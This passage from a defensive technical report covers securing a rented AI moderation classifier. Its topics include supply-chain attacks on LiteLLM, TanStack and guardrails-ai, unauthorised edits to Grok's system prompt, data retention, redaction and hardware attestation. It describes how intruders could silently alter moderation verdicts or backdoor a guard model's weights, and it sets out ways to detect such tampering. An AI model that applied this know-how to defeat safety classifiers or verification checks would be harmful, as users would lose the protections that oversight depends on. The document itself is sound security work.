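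In October, attackers took over the official process itself. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. The company quickly noticed and removed the file, but never revoked the key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the tool and found another key, which belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. The tool only needed permission to propose code changes, but this second key gave control of every repository.

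The attacker then stole keys from two engineers. A LiteLLM release normally needs approval from a special account tied to a device in the company's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker started the release with one engineer's key and approved it with the other's. Wang points out that the owner's key would have allowed the attacker to remove the rule anyway.

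*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the official system built and signed the malicious version. This time the Docker images also carried the malware, including those tagged "latest" and "main-stable". Among other things, the malware stole the AI service keys from the gateway's database. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the release was on PyPI for less than two hours but was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By late October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

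### TanStack, OpenAI and Guardrails AI

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, without needing a stolen password. According to NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, their code got into TanStack's automated build and took a short-lived key from its memory, so the packages appeared under the project's real identity. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* adds that the malware could reportedly produce valid attestations.

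According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached two employees' devices and stole a limited set of credentials from code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and required Mac users to update their OpenAI apps. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or production systems, but a moderation customer cannot verify this. OpenAI says the download would have been prevented by a setting that refuses very new packages. It had started to install that setting, but these two devices did not have it yet.

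Later the same day, attackers published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a Python library that developers use to check a language model's inputs and outputs. Gurucul, citing the project's advisory, says the attack began with an employee's stolen GitHub key. Researchers found the malicious version within about two hours, according to Rapid7.

The guardrails-ai attack comes closest to a compromised moderation supplier, but OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) describes malware that steals credentials and spreads to other packages, and doesn't mention altered checks. The risk to verdicts is therefore inferred from the access the intruders had. Anyone who can run code inside a gateway can rewrite what it returns, and the attackers behind the malicious LiteLLM releases could do this wherever those releases ran as a gateway. They had little reason to, because stolen keys are easier to turn into money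 than false verdicts, but a harasser or a government might have other motives. The lack of known cases of altered verdicts is only weakly reassuring, since a careful intruder would leave few signs.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

An insider can change an AI system's behaviour without malware. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said someone had bypassed its code review and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. In February, the company had blamed an employee for another unapproved edit, an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

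If a classifier's policy is written in a prompt, one edited sentence could likewise change its verdicts on a whole category. Users noticed Grok's behaviour within hours because its answers were public and bizarre, but nobody outside the operator sees a classifier's verdicts.

### What each control would have stopped

| Control | What it would have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
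| Packages fixed by hash | Automatic installation of the malicious LiteLLM, TanStack and guardrails-ai releases | SolarWinds, whose customers chose to install the update |
| Waiting a day or more before installing | The same Python releases, even for people who were updating; the infection of OpenAI's two devices | SolarWinds, where discovery took nine months |
| Narrow, short-lived keys | Probably the March upload of LiteLLM; the takeover of its repositories in October | TanStack, where the attackers used a short-lived key before it expired |
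| Restricted outbound traffic | Sending stolen keys to lookalike domains; remote control of the SolarWinds backdoor | Theft through a permitted service; altered verdicts |
| Signed verdicts | Changes made in a gateway | Changes made inside the vendor |
| Independent check of a sample | Nothing in these cases, but it would reveal large or lasting changes to verdicts | A few altered verdicts; theft of text or keys |

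Fixing packages by hash is the easiest of these to set up. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version. A version number alone is weaker protection than a hash, as the redirected Trivy labels showed. Common tools can write a lock file with a hash for every package, though "pip freeze" records only names and versions. Operators can also select Docker images by hash instead of by a label such as "latest". A hash doesn't show that the file was safe, so an operator who updated its lock file on the morning of 21 October could have recorded the hash of the malware.

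### Delaying releases without delaying repairs

An operator who does want to update can protect itself by waiting. Package installers can refuse any release younger than a set age, and PyPI uses three days as its example. Four malicious Python releases in 2026 (LiteLLM in March and October, guardrails-ai, and the telephone library Telnyx) were each discovered within about two hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them all. But waiting works only if somebody else finds the malware in that time, and the March LiteLLM malware was found only because the attackers made a programming mistake.

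Waiting to update also delays security fixes. On 15 October 2026, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) relayed advice to install LiteLLM's latest patch immediately. An operator who always waited three days would have left a serious flaw open. Six days later, the gateway's newest release was malware that stole credentials, and an operator who always updated at once would have installed it.

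A workable rule is to exempt only the version that a security notice lists as the fix for a flaw. The operator can install that version at once, record its hash and keep the waiting period for everything else. An operator who did this on 15 October would have had the fix, and the waiting period would still have blocked the malicious release. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools that propose updates automatically, already skip the waiting period for security fixes by default.

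LiteLLM (2026) warns that, with AI agents, attackers can use a published patch as a blueprint for exploiting the flaw before users have upgraded. It is therefore setting up a private registry to provide early access to fixes for the most severe flaws. An operator can also gain some time by making the gateway reachable only from its own servers, so that an attacker on the internet cannot exploit the flaw directly.

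### Keys and outgoing connections

The tutoring service can give its moderation code a key that works only for the moderation endpoint, if the vendor offers one. OpenAI's endpoint is free, so such a key would be of little use to a thief who wanted to run expensive models, but the thief could still use up the service's call limit and cause an outage. The chatbot should have a separate key with a spending limit.

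Short-lived keys help most when attackers need time to use what they steal. In March, as many as five days may have passed between the theft of LiteLLM's publishing key and the attackers' upload. A key that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by then. The TanStack attackers used the key during the build, before it expired. Short lifetimes also do little while malware remains on the machine, because it can steal each new key.

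Both attacks on LiteLLM followed leaks that somebody had already noticed. Aqua knew about the theft from Trivy 18 days before TeamPCP attacked, and LiteLLM's master key stayed valid for more than four months after the company removed it from public view. After replacing a key, an operator should test that the old one no longer works.

Limiting outgoing connections can stop malware from sending stolen keys away. A moderation server needs to contact very few addresses, so the operator can allow those and block the rest. The list has to contain exact addresses, because both LiteLLM attacks used domains that a person skimming a log could mistake for LiteLLM's own. CISA said in 2021 that blocking all outgoing connections from the servers affected by the SolarWinds attack would have neutralised the backdoor. This protection is weaker on build servers, which usually need access to GitHub. Datadog's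 *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how the malware planted in Trivy, when it could not reach its own server, tried to upload the stolen data to a public GitHub repository in the victim's account.

### Signed verdicts

Web encryption protects a verdict on its way from the vendor to the gateway and from the gateway to the operator's product, but inside the gateway the verdict is plain text, and an intruder there can edit it. A vendor could prevent this by signing each verdict with a private key the gateway doesn't have. The signature would have to cover the scores, the time, a hash of the message and a random number the operator sent with the request. Without the hash and the random number, an intruder could save a genuine "harmless" verdict and attach it to a different message.

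If the vendor doesn't offer signatures, the operator can get much the same protection by calling the moderation endpoint directly and using the gateway only for the chatbot. Neither signatures nor direct calls help against an intruder inside the vendor who can have false verdicts signed, as the attackers did with SolarWinds' update and LiteLLM's October release.

### Checking a sample of verdicts

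The operator can look for altered verdicts by comparing the vendor's with those of a second classifier. Suppose the tutoring service runs a guard model in-house on all its students' messages. Both classifiers have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are unrelated. An intruder in the gateway suppresses one in ten of the vendor's correct flags, or 450 a day. These are the messages that the guard model flags and the vendor apparently doesn't:

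| Type of message | Number a day |
|---|---|
| Harmless, wrongly flagged by the guard model | 9,850 |
| Harmful, missed by the vendor | 450 |
| Harmful, flag suppressed by the intruder | 405 |
| Total | 10,705 |

The service picks 200 of these messages at random and resends them to the vendor from a second account, bypassing the gateway. On average, seven or eight will come back flagged this time, and the chance that none will is about one in 2,000. Without tampering, only a few verdicts close to the threshold should change, and a score that jumps from 0.03 to 0.94 would be hard to explain.

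The check also works against a much narrower attack, though more slowly. If the intruder protects a single account that sends 20 harmful messages a day, a daily sample of 200 has about a 90% chance of including at least one within a week. The sampling would almost certainly miss a single protected message.

Sending messages again doesn't help if the intruder is inside the vendor and alters every customer's verdicts, because the repeated call returns the same false answer. People then have to read the day's sample of 200 messages. Normally about 9 would be harmful, compared with 16 under the attack. That difference could be chance on a single day, but over a week the totals would be about 61 and 112. At 30 seconds a message, the reading costs about $30 a day. A small operator could run the guard model on a tenth of its traffic and still have about a thousand disagreements a day to sample from.

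Someone who tampered with a guard model's weights before the operator downloaded them could make the model fail on particular inputs while leaving it accurate on ordinary tests. An acceptance test would probably miss this because it contains only a small selection of possible messages. The operator should download the model from its original publisher, compare the hash with the one the publisher lists, and choose a file format that can't run code when it loads. The hash will reveal a change made after publication, but not one made by the publisher or by an intruder on the publisher's systems. Comparing the model's verdicts with those of a vendor's classifier built on a different base model protects against tampering with either one, since an intruder would have to compromise both suppliers to keep the verdicts in agreement.

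### After a supplier reports an intrusion

Removing a malicious package is not enough, so Datadog advises anyone who installed one to replace every key the affected machine could reach and rebuild important systems from clean copies. The new keys should go only onto rebuilt machines, because malware left on an old one could steal them too.

The operator should also ask the supplier whether the intruder could have changed verdicts, and for how long. The October attacker first got into LiteLLM eleven days before the malicious release. If verdicts had been exposed for that long, the tutoring service would have to recheck 22 million messages and replies. Seven machines like those in the earlier cost estimate would take about eleven days to do this, at a cost of about $1,850. Staff could start reading the newly flagged messages on the first day, provided the service had kept the texts.

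## Limiting the user data that reaches the vendor

An intruder at a vendor can steal only the texts the vendor receives, so an operator can limit the damage by sending less and by choosing a service that stores nothing. Under its current terms, OpenAI keeps no copy of text sent to its moderation endpoint, but it keeps the same text for up to 30 days if it arrives as part of a chatbot request. A filter on the tutoring service's own machines could keep 95% of students' messages in-house, but the service would miss about 90 more harmful messages a day. The messages it still sent to the vendor would be the most sensitive ones, so it would also have to remove names from them.

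### What leaves the operator's systems

A moderation request often contains more than the latest message, and may include the chatbot's reply and earlier parts of the conversation. When an operator asks for moderation scores along with a generated reply, OpenAI also checks what the chatbot sends to outside tools and what those tools return. If the tutoring chatbot can look up a student's marks, the classifier could receive the student's name and grades along with a question about fractions.

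Each request also carries the operator's key and arrives at a known time, so the vendor can tell that the text came from a tutoring service, and probably from a teenager. The vendor sees the network address of the service's server if that server makes the call, or the student's address if the phone app calls the vendor directly. An account number attached to each request would let the vendor link everything one student has written, even without a name.

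Flagged messages are unusually sensitive. Seven of OpenAI's thirteen categories concern self-harm, sex or crime, which a student may have told only a chatbot about. Wrongly flagged messages can be just as private, such as a question about contraception or an essay about a parent's drinking. The scores are sensitive too, because a record that links an account number to a self-harm score of 0.94 reveals something about a student's health even if the vendor has deleted the message.

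The operator needs a list of these data flows partly because it has to explain them to users. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Europe's top court put the duty to inform users on the company that collects their data.

### What vendors keep

Retention can depend on which of a vendor's services the operator calls. OpenAI's moderation endpoint doesn't log or store the text it receives, but most of its other endpoints log text for up to 30 days so that OpenAI can look for misuse. The Responses endpoint, which many chatbots use, also saves each exchange for at least 30 days by default. A developer can prevent that second copy by setting "store" to false, but the misuse log remains. OpenAI doesn't train on text from its developer services unless the customer opts in.

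| Service | Text kept by default | Training on the text | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | None | Only if the customer opts in | No stored text to review |
| OpenAI's scores returned with a chatbot's reply | Up to 30 days in the abuse log, plus any saved exchange | Only if the customer opts in | Possible |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models, from version 5 | At least 30 days | Only with permission | Automated review by default |
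| Microsoft's filter for Azure OpenAI | None in the filter; separate abuse monitoring may keep a sample | Not to improve the filter, without consent | Possible for the sample |

The separate moderation endpoint is therefore better for privacy if the chatbot doesn't use an OpenAI model. If it does, OpenAI receives every message anyway and normally logs it.

Microsoft collects its sample when its systems detect possible violations, so the sample is not random. A vendor that kept only the most suspicious-looking 1% of the tutoring service's traffic would have most of the students' threats and confessions. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety*, the service does not store input texts or images during detection, apart from certain customer-supplied content. Google's Model Armor stores nothing by default.

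Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a check that discards each request immediately will miss it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the rule also applies when the model runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The rule does not cover Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheap model in Anthropic's moderation example, but Anthropic generally doesn't offer zero retention in any workspace that has access to a covered model. A developer who enabled Fable for coding could therefore end zero retention for a Haiku classifier in the same workspace. Keeping the classifier in its own workspace avoids this.

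A vendor may agree to store data in a region without agreeing to process it there. OpenAI offers both in the United States and in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, but only storage in most other regions, including the United Kingdom. A British tutoring service could therefore choose the UK region and still have its messages processed abroad. If an endpoint stores nothing, a promise about storage protects very little. OpenAI's list of models eligible for regional handling also includes omni-moderation-latest but not the dated version, so an operator that uses the dated version should ask whether it qualifies.

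Other companies, known as subprocessors, may handle the text on its way to the model. For its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare's network to decrypt incoming requests within the region, so Cloudflare belongs on the operator's list of companies that handle user data, even if the operator has no account with it. A gateway on the operator's side may also keep its own log of every message, whatever the vendor promises.

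### What zero data retention covers

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff can't review them. Customers have to apply. An operator that uses only the moderation endpoint gains little, because that endpoint already stores nothing. The promise is more useful to an operator that uses a general language model as its classifier.

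OpenAI lists several exceptions:

- It scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image its classifier flags, for manual review.
- Some features store data regardless, including batch jobs, uploaded files and saved conversations. An operator that rechecks a month of old messages in a batch leaves a copy at OpenAI until somebody deletes it.
- The machines that run the model may keep encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours to speed up similar requests.
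- OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, with advance notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the content its classifiers flag and let people read it.
- The promise covers content, not account details or usage statistics.

The vendor's power to withdraw zero retention is a particular concern for moderation, because an operator that forwards only suspicious messages sends traffic with an unusually high share of harmful content. A tutoring company might look to an automated system like a customer with many dangerous users. The operator should tell the vendor in advance what the traffic is for.

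OpenAI and Anthropic are developing ways to look for misuse over longer periods without holding the text. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing lets automated systems examine related requests kept in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can also keep the data in the customer's own cloud account and send alerts to the customer. Both schemes still leave a log of user text, which a small tutoring company may protect less well than the vendor would.

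Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a model processes it, could let an operator check part of a vendor's promise not to keep users' text.

### When promises and controls gave way

**A court stopped OpenAI from deleting output logs.** The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted its logs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. A district judge rejected OpenAI's challenge on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

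*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) confirms that the order covered message content from consumer chats and from developer customers without a zero retention agreement. An operator that had told its users their text would be deleted after 30 days could no longer keep that promise. Customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. The same should be true of any endpoint that stores nothing.

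OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep most of the data it had already set aside. OpenAI could discard data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but had to keep preserving logs for accounts linked to dozens of named websites. In October 2025, OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could open the stored data.

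The same lawsuit later required OpenAI to disclose user conversations as well as store them. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company had to give the plaintiffs access to 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after a process meant to remove or mask private details. The newspaper had first asked for 1.4 billion. In 2026 the publishers also asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A vendor facing such a request has a strong reason to keep more data than it otherwise would. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, expect courts to issue similar orders to other AI companies.

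**The Mixpanel breach exposed developers' account details but not their users' messages.** OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used its developer website. Hackers got into Mixpanel with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). They took names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. OpenAI states in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that the breach exposed no prompts, responses or access keys. Mixpanel learned of the intrusion on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the stolen dataset on 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

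The tutoring service would still have been affected if it had removed every name from its students' messages, because the stolen details belonged to the people who manage its account. A thief could use those details to write a convincing email asking a developer for the service's key.

**The Discord breach exposed identity documents and some messages.** Discord, a chat platform, used an outside company called 5CA for customer support. *Discord confirms support vendor hack exposing user data and government IDs* (Gülen, 2025) reports that intruders gained access on 20 September 2025 and that Discord disclosed the breach on 3 October. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government ID exposed. They had sent the photos to appeal decisions about their age. The hackers claimed to have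 more than two million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. 5CA denied that anyone had compromised its systems, according to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025).

The intruders could also read what users had written to Discord's support and safety teams, but not their other messages on the platform. An operator that lets users appeal a verdict creates the same kind of message store. A student who disputes a block will probably quote the blocked message, and the helpdesk company may keep it for years after the classifier's vendor has deleted it.

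### Filtering locally first

The tutoring service can run a small classifier on its own machines and forward only suspicious messages to the vendor. Suppose this filter forwards 5% of all student messages, including 98% of the harmful ones, and the vendor still catches 90% of the harmful messages it receives.

| Per day | Without a filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the vendor receives | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
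| Harmful messages among them | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| Share of received messages that are harmful | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| Harmful messages caught | 4,500 | 4,410 |
| Harmful messages missed | 500 | 590 |
| Overall recall | 90% | 88.2% |

The service keeps 950,000 messages in-house and misses 90 more harmful ones, or about one extra miss for every 10,600 messages it keeps. The true loss could be smaller, because the vendor might also have missed many of the 100 harmful messages the filter holds back if they are hard to recognise. At worst, the vendor would have caught all 100, and overall recall with the filter would be 88%.

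That tradeoff seems good for swearing but doubtful for suicide notes. The service can set the filter to forward more. If it forwarded 10% of messages, including 99.5% of the harmful ones (also invented figures), it would miss only about 23 more harmful messages than it would without a filter, and would still keep 900,000 messages in-house.

A filter that forwards 98% of harmful messages overall can still miss a large share of one category. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 harmful messages are about self-harm, and the filter forwards only 160 of them. If it forwards 4,740 of the other 4,800, the total is still 4,900, but one in five messages about self-harm never reaches the vendor. The 865 harmful examples from the acceptance test are enough to measure the overall rate to within about one percentage point, but the service needs extra examples for the categories it cares about most. It should also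 test replies separately, as in the acceptance test.

A filter can also reduce the reviewers' work. Without one, the vendor wrongly flags 9,950 harmless messages a day. A filter that passes on only 45,100 harmless messages would reduce that to 451 at the same 1% rate. The real number will be higher, because the filter forwards the harmless messages that look most like harmful ones.

A filter does little to protect the students with the most to lose, because it cuts the messages the vendor receives by 95% but the harmful ones by only 2%. To protect those students, the service has to change what each message contains.

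### Removing identifying details

The easiest details to remove are those sent alongside the text, such as names, account numbers and email addresses. The service can replace them with a new random number for each message. It keeps the list that matches these numbers to students, so it can still act on the vendor's verdict. A permanent code for each student would be worse, because the vendor could use it to link all of that student's messages.

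Identifying details inside the text are harder to remove. A student might write that she is the only girl in Mr Patel's top set at Hillside and has started cutting herself again. Replacing the names with TEACHER and SCHOOL hides much of the identifying information, and the classifier can still detect the self-harm, but a classmate who read the message might recognise her.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal details and can run on the operator's own machine. Wyldcode cites results from a corrected public benchmark, where the model found 98.1% of the tokens containing personal details, and 96.8% of what it masked was personal. If students' messages contained a hypothetical 100,000 such tokens a day, about 1,900 would get through. If the service also filtered messages locally and forwarded only 5% of them, about 95 of those tokens would reach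 the vendor. Teenagers' nicknames and misspellings will probably cause the model to miss more.

OpenAI's experience suggests that masking is imperfect. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve the model. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. These were consumer chats, not text from developers' products.

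**Redaction can make a classifier less accurate.** *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026) tested general-purpose methods of altering text for privacy and found that strong protection often severely reduced the detection of hate speech. The paper proposes a gentler method, AgnoSpeech, which removes direct identifiers, scores each remaining word by how much it helps a stand-in classifier recognise hate, and by default keeps the top-scoring 60%. An optional last step restores some deleted words at random to keep the text readable. The tutoring service could not use this method without changes, because it selects words that signal hate rather than words that reveal a plan for suicide.

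The text that replaces a redacted detail may also affect accuracy. *Redakto* (2026) compares random masks, generic masks and labels that name the type of detail, using classifiers trained on unredacted text. The vendor's model was probably also trained on unredacted text, and an operator can run the same comparison on its own labelled messages.

Suppose the vendor flags 779 of the 865 harmful examples in their original form. After redaction, it misses 20 of those but catches 5 that it missed before. (These figures are invented.) McNemar's test, described earlier for silent updates, gives

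(20 − 5)² / (20 + 5) = 225 / 25 = 9

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 370 comparisons. Recall fell by 1.7 percentage points, so redacting everything would cause the service to miss about 87 more messages a day. That is nearly the same loss as with the local filter, so the service should read the 20 newly missed texts before accepting it.

Some redacted messages may have lost the detail that made them harmful. If a 13-year-old describes a sexual relationship with a man of 24, removing both ages hides that a child is involved. The service should mask birth dates but leave ages. It also has to keep words for religions and ethnic groups, because a classifier can't recognise hatred of a group if the group's name has been removed.

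### Sending shorter passages, less history or only a sample

If a student pastes in a 2,000-character essay with one alarming paragraph, the local filter can forward only that paragraph to the vendor, with a sentence on either side. This keeps the rest of the essay private but may cause more false flags, because a line from Hamlet about suicide, for example, looks much worse without the essay around it.

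If the service sends the previous nine messages with every new one, each message leaves the company up to ten times, and the vendor receives up to nine million extra copies a day. This conversation history helps catch harmful requests spread over several messages, so the service could still send it, but only when the latest message gets an uncertain score. If that happened for 2% of messages, the vendor would receive at most 180,000 extra copies a day.

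Random sampling doesn't work as the main protection. If the service sent the vendor a random tenth of its messages, the vendor would see 500 of each day's 5,000 harmful ones and catch 450, for an overall recall of 9%. Sampling is more useful for checking a classifier that runs in-house. A random 1% of messages contains about 50 harmful ones a day, or 1,500 in a month. If people label a month's sample, the service can measure each classifier's recall to within about 1.5 points.

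Testing also exposes user data. If the reference set contains real messages, the service sends the same 1,000 harmful texts to the vendor every night, and some of the students who wrote them may still be in school. The service should remove the identifying details by hand before the first run. At a minute per text, this takes about 17 hours, and each text needs it only once.

### Material that customers must not send

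OpenAI forbids customers from submitting known child sexual abuse material and tells them not to send suspected material to its ordinary moderation model. Approved organisations can use a separate image classifier, but only in a standalone request, not as part of a chatbot call.

A tutoring service that accepts photos of handwritten homework can't know what a student will upload, so it needs to run its own check before sending images to the vendor. It can compare a fingerprint of each image with lists of known abuse images, hold back any match and follow the legal reporting procedure. This won't catch abuse images that aren't on the lists, so staff also need a way to quarantine images that they or users find suspicious.

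OpenAI's ordinary model would not fill that gap even if customers could send it such images. Its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so an image sent alone scores 0. Code that treats the 0 as "safe" would let the image through. The service also has to keep quarantined images out of its reference set and out of any old items it later sends to the vendor for rechecking.

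## Getting proof of which model gave the verdict

Confidential computing keeps messages private, and the machine's chip can also sign a record of the code and model weights it has loaded, which lets an operator check which model gave a particular verdict. Researchers found that confidential computing slowed a language model about the size of Llama Guard 3 by 3% to 16%. A full mathematical proof doesn't require trusting the chip maker, but producing one still takes 40 to 95 times as long as running the model. Both methods need the vendor's cooperation, and neither shows that the verdict is right.

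### Three things called attestation

Vendors use the word "attestation" for three kinds of evidence. Only the hardware report concerns the verdict that a student's message received this morning.

| Kind | What it shows | Whom the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's declaration | The vendor states that it follows certain secure practices | The vendor |
| Build record | Which source code and build system a file came from | The build platform, and the people who control the source code |
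| Hardware report | Which code and weights a machine has loaded | The chip maker, and whoever inspected the code |

### The US government's declaration form

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024) describes the best-known declaration, a form listing minimum requirements for secure development. Software producers had to attest that they met these requirements before federal agencies could use their products. CISA and the White House budget office released the form in March 2024. If a producer couldn't sign, the agency had to ask the budget office for more time, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

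The requirement ended on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and told each agency to set its own rules according to risk. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, disagrees that the process was burdensome. SAFECode, the industry group Lipner directs, objected mainly that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework.

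Agencies may still use the form, and a private operator can ask its vendor to sign it too. The signed form gives the operator a promise to hold the vendor to, but no evidence about any verdict. A vendor with undiscovered intruders on its build server, as SolarWinds had, could sign in good faith. Vought also suggests that a contract for a cloud platform should entitle the customer to an SBOM of the software running in production, which would suit a rented classifier better than the form does.

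### Build records and signed models

A build record, or *provenance*, names the source code a package came from, the process that built it and who ran that process. *Build*, part of the SLSA industry specification for supply chain security, grades these records by how hard they are to forge.

| Level | What the producer supplies | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A build record, possibly unsigned | Mistakes; an attacker can easily forge it |
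| 2 | A record signed by a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The same, from a platform that isolates builds from each other and from its signing key | Tampering during the build |

The record usually follows in-toto, an open format that ties a signed statement to the hash of a file. Many projects sign with Sigstore, a set of free tools. Google (2025) explains that Sigstore links each signature to a developer's or program's existing login, so nobody has to guard a long-lived key. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, where a project can look for ones it didn't make.

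If LiteLLM had been publishing Level 2 records, an installer that required them would have rejected the malicious versions of March 2026. Attackers uploaded those versions directly with a stolen key, so LiteLLM's build platform would have had no record of them. The same installer would have accepted October's malicious version, because the official system built it. Level 3 is meant to stop attacks like the one on TanStack, where the malware ran inside an official build.

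Models need signatures too, and the signature has to cover more than the weights. Many classifiers come with a small settings file that names their outputs. Someone who swapped "safe" and "unsafe" in that file would reverse every verdict without touching the weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that prevents this. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the bundle and signs the whole list. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in its NGC catalogue this way.

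Like a hash, a signature can't reveal tampering that happened before publication. The tutoring service can use these tools to check its gateway, client library and any guard model it downloads, but not a rented classifier, because it never receives the classifier's files.

### What tests from outside can't settle

Without the files, an operator can still try to identify a model from its answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of doing this for cases where a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model, often a quantised copy that stores the same weights with less numerical precision.

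| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's writing style | 49–52% accuracy in telling full from quantised models, where guessing gives 50% |
| Ask the model what it is | It gave its family and developer at best; an instruction to claim another identity usually fooled the check |
| Compare many answers statistically (Model Equality Testing) | Under 20% power for a smaller model; about 5%, the rate of false alarms, for a larger one when a fifth of answers came from the quantised copy |
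| Run standard benchmarks | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 on a general knowledge test, and its quantised copy 77.8 |
| Compare answers word for word with a local copy | No provider's output matched exactly, even with randomness turned off |
| Compare log probabilities | The most sensitive check, but it needs a local copy and a provider that returns the numbers |

These checks can catch a crude swap. Cai and colleagues cite earlier research that could tell unrelated models apart by style about 98% of the time. But a provider that recognises fixed questions can send only those to the real model, as it can with a reference set. It can also hide the randomness setting, which makes it easy to blame a poor benchmark score on chance.

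The study covered models that write text, and a moderation verdict gives an outsider even less evidence of which model produced it. If a quantised copy of a classifier changed one verdict in 500, it would change four on the tutoring service's reference set of 2,000 texts. That would be hard to distinguish from the two or three that already change between identical runs. The score tracking that Chauvin and colleagues inspired might pick up the difference, but it detects only changes, so if the vendor was already running the wrong model on the day of the acceptance test, every later comparison will look normal.

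Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. They consider hardware attestation the most robust alternative because it identifies the weights directly instead of inferring them from answers.

### Hardware attestation, step by step

Cai and colleagues describe how to build an attested service from an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip of the Hopper or Blackwell generation. With a classifier in place of their language model, it works like this:

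1. The vendor publishes the code that runs the classifier. Anyone can compute from it the *measurement*, a hash that the machine should report.
2. When the machine starts, the processor sets aside memory that the machine's administrators can't read. It hashes the core of the operating system and the startup files as they load, and a startup program then checks the disk.
3. The classifier program hashes the model weights before using them. It runs the model on the graphics chip, which has protected memory of its own and an encrypted link to the processor.
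4. The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
5. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and identifies the program's public key. A chain of certificates leads from the chip's signing key back to its maker.
6. The operator's server checks the certificates and the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. It then sends messages only over a connection that the program's own key secures.

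Without the last step, a vendor could show a report from one machine and answer from another.

The program can tie each verdict to one model version by signing it as described earlier, with the hash of the weights included in the signed data. This also closes the gap that ordinary signed verdicts leave for an intruder inside the vendor, because the private key exists only inside the measured program, and installing an altered program changes the measurement.

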